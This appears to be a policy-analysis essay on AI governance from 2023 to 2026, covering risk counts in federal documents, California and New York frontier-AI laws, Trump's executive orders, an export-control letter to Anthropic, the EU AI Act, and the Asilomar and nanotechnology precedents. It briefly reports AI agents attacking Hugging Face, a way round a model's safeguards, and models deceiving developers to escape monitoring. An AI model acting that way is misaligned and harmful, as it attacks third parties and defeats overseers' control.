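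### What lawmakers wrote and heard

For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to record which risks appear in 684 American federal documents. The documents date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include proposed and enacted laws. The researchers counted a risk as covered in detail if a document set out clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph. The table gives some of their results.

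| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
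| Dangers from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Officials wrote about discrimination more than twice as often as about AI pursuing its own goals, the danger that most worries Yudkowsky. They neglected the environment and jobs, as critics say, but they neglected that danger about as much. National security received far more attention than any of these subjects. It therefore seems more likely than the others to have crowded out workers' interests, although it overlaps with catastrophic risk on cyber-attacks and weapons.

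A count of documents reflects lawmakers' time only roughly, since a minor bill counts as much as a major one. Hung and colleagues also left out general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. Civil rights law, for example, may protect someone from a biased algorithm, but no older law deals with a model that resists human control.

Leach examined six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with witnesses drawn largely from the technology industry. She agrees with Gebru that senators neglected present harms, but she found that three ideas dominated the hearings: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that America needed to stay ahead of other countries. Senators often repeated witnesses' claims about benefits but left out their caveats. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of a possible pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

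Leach selected and interpreted passages instead of measuring how long senators spent on each subject, and two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. Still, her account suggests that promises distracted lawmakers more than warnings did. Hopes of curing cancer and fear of losing to China are accelerationist arguments, and they can make both a discriminatory algorithm and a possible catastrophe seem worth accepting.

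AlgorithmWatch gives one good example of people worried about catastrophe gaining access to an important lawmaker. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Showing that this access distracted him from present harms would also require evidence that he dropped some work on them.

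### Do present harms crowd out preparation?

Some people complain instead that warnings of catastrophe are being dismissed. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the *Nature* editorial, which told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", as an attempt to push the subject aside. Britain's House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, but it said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and that early-warning signs were lacking. If those signs are lacking, someone has to spend time developing them.

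In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, seemed to put present harms ahead of catastrophic risks when he signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes. One of his reasons for the veto was that the bill did not address dangers from smaller, specialised models, which is close to an argument about present harms. His other reason was that it could burden California's companies and hinder innovation, so the veto is at least as good an example of putting near-term innovation first.

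The last row of the table is more troubling, because it shows that by January 2026 only nine federal documents had mentioned the dangers of interacting agents, and only one had covered them in detail. Six months later a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The government had clearly prepared too little, but there is no evidence that work on discrimination was the reason. The complaint that present harms draw attention away from catastrophe therefore has the same flaw as the opposite complaint, since neglect of one subject doesn't show that attention to the other caused it.

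Partisanship is a more likely cause. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that the subject might become tied to political parties, as climate change had, and that scientists might understate a danger to avoid seeming alarmist. By September 2026 the president was calling AI catastrophe a hoax, and his objection was unrelated to whether such warnings drew attention away from algorithmic bias.

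### Joining the two agendas

Several scholars tried to resolve this dispute before ChatGPT made it widely known. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones was a mistake because the two are connected. For example, a method for explaining why a model rejected a loan application might also help show whether a model is deceiving its overseers.

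Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed in 2020 that researchers replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. This makes some disagreements easier to see. A cyber-attack by today's agents involves existing technology and could happen soon, but its worst effects are uncertain and might be extreme, so it fits neither label.

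In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the camps seek what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons, instead of trying to agree on principles. Such an agreement is possible here. Gebru and Torres think nobody should try to build AGI, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, though each side rejects the other's reasons. But when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Gebru's institute published a reply calling for a focus on concrete present harms. People evidently care about the reasons for a policy as well as the policy, perhaps because the reasons determine what they will be asked to support next.

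*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics could make other existential risks worse. Propaganda that destroyed trust between two governments, for instance, might make nuclear war more likely. Longtermists can accept this argument on their own terms. It gives them a reason to care about propaganda, but hardly any reason to care about one wrongful arrest, which is what AlgorithmWatch complains about.

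Roytburg and Miller's suggestions are more practical. They want conferences to bring safety and ethics researchers together, with reviewers from both fields, and they want tests that require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly. They also want each field to borrow the other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help people audit it for bias, and ethicists' experience of consulting affected communities could help people decide which human values a model should follow.

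### Incident reports and scarce staff

A duty to report serious incidents is a promising test of such cooperation, because both camps want to know what AI systems actually do. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, as Allaham and colleagues point out, so they tend to miss failures that journalists don't hear about. Binding rules are still uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares jurisdictions on incident reporting and three other areas of AI governance, and finds that only the European Union has binding, AI-wide law in all four.

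The camps would still have to agree on what counts as a serious incident. If companies had to report only injuries or large losses, they could have left out the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and cost little. A welfare agency's algorithm might wrongly reject thousands of claims without any single rejection looking like an incident. A useful law would therefore need one trigger for dangerous behaviour, even during a test, and another for patterns of harm across many people. It would have to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that train it. Neither camp would have to give up anything important to support such a law, so incident reporting suits Stix and Maas's approach.

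It is much harder to agree on how to use people's time. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the government ruled out a focus on bias but kept several catastrophic risks on the institute's list. Because the staff could not study everything, this is the clearest case of public resources staying with one agenda when they might have gone to the other. But ministers cited national security and crime to justify the change.

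An agreement that leaves principles aside can't settle that kind of dispute, because the disagreement is about the policy itself. Shared tests would help a little, since both groups of researchers need access to the same models. But a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon probably can't audit decisions about welfare payments, so the institute would still have to choose whom to hire. Parliament could set a minimum budget for each kind of work, or make another regulator, with its own staff, responsible for bias. If such agencies also published how many hours they spent on each risk, critics could see whether work on catastrophe had taken time away from present harms.

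## What rules were made when each side was ahead?

Governments have tried to control the most powerful AI models with presidential orders, state laws, an export-control letter and a European statute. The table compares eight measures and gives their status in December 2026. Several use the number of computing operations needed to train a model as a rough guide to its power. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which no known model had reached when President Biden adopted it in 2023.

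| Measure | Harms it addresses | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, discrimination, job loss | Developers of the largest models; federal agencies | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Developers of the largest models | 10²⁶ operations and a $100 million training cost | State attorney general | Vetoed September 2024 |
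| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general and a new state office | Takes effect January 2027 |
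| Trump's order, December 2025 | The burden of state AI laws | Federal agencies | A state law that officials consider onerous | Justice and Commerce Departments | State laws on frontier AI still stand |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyber-attacks | Federal agencies; companies may volunteer | A classified test of hacking ability | National Security Agency decides which models count | In effect, with its framework unpublished |
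| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Misuse by hostile foreigners | Anthropic | A reported way round a model's safeguards | Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Serious threats to health, safety, security and rights | Any company offering such a model in the EU | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

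### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 addressed present harms as well as catastrophic risks. The AGORA database of AI laws, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among the order's subjects. On those subjects, Biden mostly gave instructions to federal agencies.

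The part that bound AI developers was much narrower. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs, protections against theft and safety test results to the Commerce Department. His concerns included biological weapons, cyber-attacks and models that escape human control through deception. But a company could still release a model that did badly in the tests, as long as it reported the results.

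A president can cancel a predecessor's order with one signature, and Trump revoked this one within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), he called the reporting requirement one of his predecessor's most "radical practices" and a threat to America's lead over China. He revoked it even though it only required information and delayed nothing.

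### Two states drop the ban on dangerous releases

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone much further. Developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

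Andreessen's firm, Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, and that nobody would publish an open model if they could be held liable for what others did with it. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener then dropped a proposed new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

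Both chambers passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener turned much of their report into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, which suggests he cared more about its lighter duties than its scope.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow them. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The law doesn't require an outside audit or ban the release of a dangerous model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have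 faced a $100 million fine for a first violation.

The law's definition of an incident also leaves a gap. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

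In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it in December. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, a Democratic governor rejected a ban on dangerous releases that a Democratic legislature had passed.

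### Washington tries to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. A later Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had tried to negotiate a compromise but decided it would not protect children and musicians well enough. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the ban.

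The Senate's opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost. But Republican governors and attorneys general had also objected to it, and many of them cared more about children's safety or states' rights than about superintelligence.

By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass pre-emption of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). When that failed too, Trump signed an order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and agencies to look for funds they could withhold from those states. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law.

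A president cannot repeal a state law by order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a little over a week after the order, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The order may still have discouraged other legislatures from acting, since they might expect a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

By then some members of Congress were offering federal safety rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than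 good because its pre-emption was so sweeping. However, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the Illinois law in place. The sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act, which one auditing group praised for its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### A cancelled ceremony and a quiet signature

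Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The administration that had scrapped Biden's reporting rule soon wanted to see new models before their release. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve warned Wall Street's chief executives about the model's ability to find flaws in software, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

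Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Officials settled on a milder draft that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for security agencies to test up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

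Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and executives were already travelling to Washington. He spoke to Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He then postponed the signing, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for the delay.

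Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he later objected because he feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted more control over AI. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists had just asked him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll published the day after the postponement, 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

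On 2 June Trump signed the order without a ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical", but the signed version cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom officials and developers choose together. The order also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

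*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the test is a sounder basis for reviewing models than Biden's order was. That is fair, because a test shows what a model can do, while a count of calculations shows only how much computing went into it. But the test covers only hacking, and Biden was also worried about biological weapons and models that evade control. The test's threshold is also classified, so developers can't check it for themselves.

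Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably identify users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

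The two sides gave different reasons for the letter. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber-weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor flaws, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. That makes the danger alone a less convincing explanation, though Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate could also explain why the government treated it differently.

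The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government official had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls fit a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, better than they fit a foreigner typing questions into a website, which American law has not traditionally treated as an export. The Harvard Law Review also discusses the possibility that export law is "a strained fit".

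In late June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to show the government future frontier models before release and to help develop a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard breaches.

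### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI's next release suggests that other companies took notice. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which Altman said the government had requested. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July officials were also deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

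The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. Mills reported that it covers closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but exempts open ones. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

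Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argued that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when it can be released to the public, although no single step creates a licence. Companies have a reason to comply with "voluntary" requests because they know what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court.

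*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, makes the same complaint as Trump's opponents. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, replies that the order merely formalises the industry's existing practice of giving trusted defenders early access.

The reply is convincing about the text of the order but not about the pressure on companies. "Licensing" describes the position of Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well but that of the rest of the industry poorly, because open models are exempt and many companies with weaker systems will probably fall outside the framework. The letter to Anthropic was also closer to a product recall than a refused licence, since the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

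In May, Sacks predicted that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing, and in June he defended the letter that contributed most to that change. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models under a fair legal process, but his company lost its models without such a process.

### Europe keeps one set of duties and delays another

The European Union gave its officials a similar power by statute. Under the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk" must test them, try to reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can tell it to restrict or withdraw a model. The company can challenge a fine in court. The companies' duties began in August 2025, six months after Vance's speech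 in Paris, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

Another part of the Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and education, where a biased system can do serious harm even if it isn't especially powerful. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late.

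Europe therefore delayed rules on present harms and kept those on the most capable models. The number of businesses affected explains this more simply than a priority on catastrophe does, though critics such as Gebru might see the decision as more evidence of that priority. The delayed rules affect thousands of employers and banks that use AI to make decisions about people, while only a handful of companies train models with systemic risk.

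### Congress since the midterms

Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January, and by early December they had produced plans but no laws. AI had become an issue in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate's Democrats. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan" that included outside evaluation of models (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI and urged them to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Only the ban would directly limit how companies develop AI.

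Van Hollen responded within days. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes his proposals for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the harm their products cause and a joint congressional committee.

Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. They would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, so even a united party would need either Trump's signature or, to override him, at least 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Democrats would not need Trump's signature to investigate. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas, which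 they could use to demand the unpublished framework.

### Did law follow rhetoric?

Biden's order and Trump's revocation of it both closely matched each president's rhetoric. But in June 2026 Trump's administration took stronger action against a frontier model than Biden's had, while still describing itself as opposed to regulation. A new capability had alarmed officials responsible for banks and national security, regardless of what the president thought of doomers. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that this was less of a reversal, because Trump has always preferred broad personal discretion to ordinary rule-making. That preference explains the form of the intervention well, but not why it happened when it did.

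State laws moved almost in the opposite direction from Washington's rhetoric. No state passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI in 2023, when alarm was at its height. California and New York both did so in late 2025, when accelerationists were running AI policy in the White House. Part of the reason is that the laws took time to pass, since California's SB 53 grew out of a bill that Wiener had introduced in early 2024. Federal inaction also gave the states a reason to act, and their governors had a chance to defy Trump's attempts to stop them.

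SB 53, the RAISE Act and Europe's rules for the most capable models have survived so far. Legislatures passed all three, so no single official can revoke them. They apply to only a few very large companies and mostly require them to disclose or extend safety work that the leading developers were already doing. People with different concerns also supported them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

A rule seems to need both a statute and modest demands to last, and the measures that failed or stalled each lacked one of these. Biden's reporting rule was light and bound few companies, but it rested on an executive order. The European duties for high-risk uses were in a statute, but they were costly and affected thousands of organisations. SB 1047 would have bound few companies, but it would have exposed them to large fines and a ban on dangerous releases. Eight measures are too few to be sure of the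 pattern, and there has been little time to test it, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has yet to take effect.

Obernolte and Trahan had this problem in mind when they wrote, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that a framework must survive "changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". Government testing of frontier models before release has already survived a change of administration without a federal statute. American officials were doing it under Biden and continued under Trump, first at the renamed Commerce Department centre and then through the NSA. Companies had their own reasons to cooperate, including the government's expertise in weapons and hacking, and since June 2026 they have also had reason to fear what might happen if they refuse.

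## How can a technology be governed when priorities keep changing?

Government testing of new AI models survived a change of president partly because companies found it useful. Most rules lack such support, and they also face a timing problem that David Collingridge of Aston University described in 1980. People can easily steer a technology early on, but by the time they know what harm it does, their homes, jobs and savings depend on it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies to AI. For example, a city could easily have restricted cars in 1905, when nobody there had seen smog. By 1955 it had smog, but restricting cars was hard because people could reach its suburbs only by car.

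Collingridge thought people could ease this dilemma by taking small steps that were easy to reverse, so that mistakes would appear before everyone relied on the technology. A hospital can drop a faulty AI system in a day as long as it still employs radiologists. Acemoglu and Lensman argue for gradual adoption on similar grounds.

Law also moves slowly, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". Political attention to AI has moved faster than either the law or the evidence. Alarm was growing fastest in early 2023, when models could do little serious harm and researchers had little to study. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, in which a member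 of Canada's AI task force recalls being one of only four people out of 30 who focused on safety.

California took almost two years to get from Scott Wiener's first bill to a law in force, while Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Worried people therefore tend to write the rules, which people who don't share their worry may have to enforce.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined bacterial DNA with DNA from a virus that can cause tumours. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, plans by Berg's student Janet Mertz for a further experiment helped set off the controversy. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the new DNA would get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and infect laboratory workers. Berg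 was annoyed but postponed the experiment.

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* by a method that many laboratories could copy. In July 1974, Paul Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* explains, one type gave self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Many biologists protested, but all of them complied.

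The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists what they might owe if an experiment hurt somebody. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for Yudkowsky's institute, that his talk frightened them into producing recommendations the next day. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

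The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4). Riskier experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

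The guidelines allowed for amendments, but LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, thinks they lacked a clear process for making them. In his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, he recalls that proposals to relax the rules could look like attempts to break them. By 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to start the process, complained that change was too slow. The NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s. Walters estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists have since performed hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

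### Why AI companies are harder to pause

Like AI experts, biologists warned about their own field before anyone had been hurt, and they disagreed about whether the danger existed. They also tended to think that other people's experiments were risky and their own were safe. AI companies talk about one another in much the same way.

The greatest difference is who paid for the research. Federal agencies funded most American work on recombinant DNA, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose his grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with the technique without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him for three years. Nobody can discipline Anthropic or OpenAI this way, because investors and customers pay for their research. The federal government would need to use contracts, chip controls or a law instead.

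Privately funded companies can still exercise restraint. The NIH could not bind companies such as Genentech, but Grace finds that they followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, because they had good reasons to comply and could afford the equipment. But those companies could comply and still sell their products, while an AI company that slows down alone may lose its customers. Berg himself doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle disputes in which people had strong economic interests.

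The 1974 letter also proposed a narrower pause than the 2023 letter on AI did. It covered two types of experiment, which several of its signers would otherwise have been doing. The 2023 letter covered every model more powerful than GPT-4, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. An AI pause limited to one dangerous practice, such as letting models train their successors without supervision, would be closer to the 1974 moratorium.

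Asilomar is weak evidence that voluntary rules can prevent a disaster, because the feared disaster turned out to be impossible, or at least very unlikely. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than scientists had believed. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. If the organisms only cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the problem, but if a single escape would end civilisation, they delay that end by only about a month.

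### Nanotechnology: the danger that left the budget

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that runaway copies might destroy life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explains that he feared people would be so charmed by the benefits that they would ignore the risks.

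Officials repeated Drexler's promises about nanotechnology but left out his warning. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, describes how Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, campaigned for a respectable research programme without Drexler's more extravagant claims. When President Clinton announced the programme in January 2000, he spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel. Bill Joy's essay on self-replicating machines appeared that spring, but McCray found no direct evidence that it affected the debate in Congress. That autumn, Congress approved $465 million, 72 percent more than the year before.

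In 2003 Congress considered paying for a study of whether the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed was feasible. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. In an opinion piece sympathetic to Drexler, The New Atlantis reported that a trade group had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study dropped. The industry made products such as stain-resistant trousers and sunscreen, and did not want customers to worry about a global catastrophe.

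By then Drexler was also trying to end concern about grey goo. He had concluded that a desktop factory whose parts could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to build a runaway replicator. He now thought the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful technology while competing with one another.

Safety research turned to ordinary toxicity, such as whether carbon nanotubes or tiny particles of silver harm the workers who handle them. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), from Congress's auditors, reports that federal spending on this research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5 percent of the programme. The auditors doubted these totals because 18 percent of the 2010 projects they reviewed were not clearly about safety. But the work has lasted, and the programme is now under its fifth president.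 The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) requests $1.45 billion for the programme and still lists responsible development as one of its five spending categories.

AI's supporters have also raised money with visions of a transformed world while dismissing the fears those visions raise. But nobody has built an assembler, so ignoring grey goo has done no harm so far, whereas AI agents have already attacked companies. And because the government paid for much of American nanotechnology, Congress could drop the study of an embarrassing danger and pay for research on a more mundane one every year. Congress has no such control over an AI company's research budget. For comparison, 5 percent of the $828 billion that five technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would be about $41 billion, roughly 40 times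 what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the $828 billion pays for buildings and equipment, and companies do safety research of their own.

### Triggers and incident reports

A capability trigger imposes a duty once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a virus. The levels of containment at Asilomar worked in a similar way. People who disagree about the future can support such a rule, because those who think no model will ever become that capable expect it to impose almost no burden. The rule can also stay in force for a decade without being triggered and still apply when it is needed.

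Its main weakness is the test. Anthropic's quick biology tests, for instance, stopped producing clear results as its models improved. The hacking test in Trump's June order is classified, so officials could raise the threshold without the public noticing.

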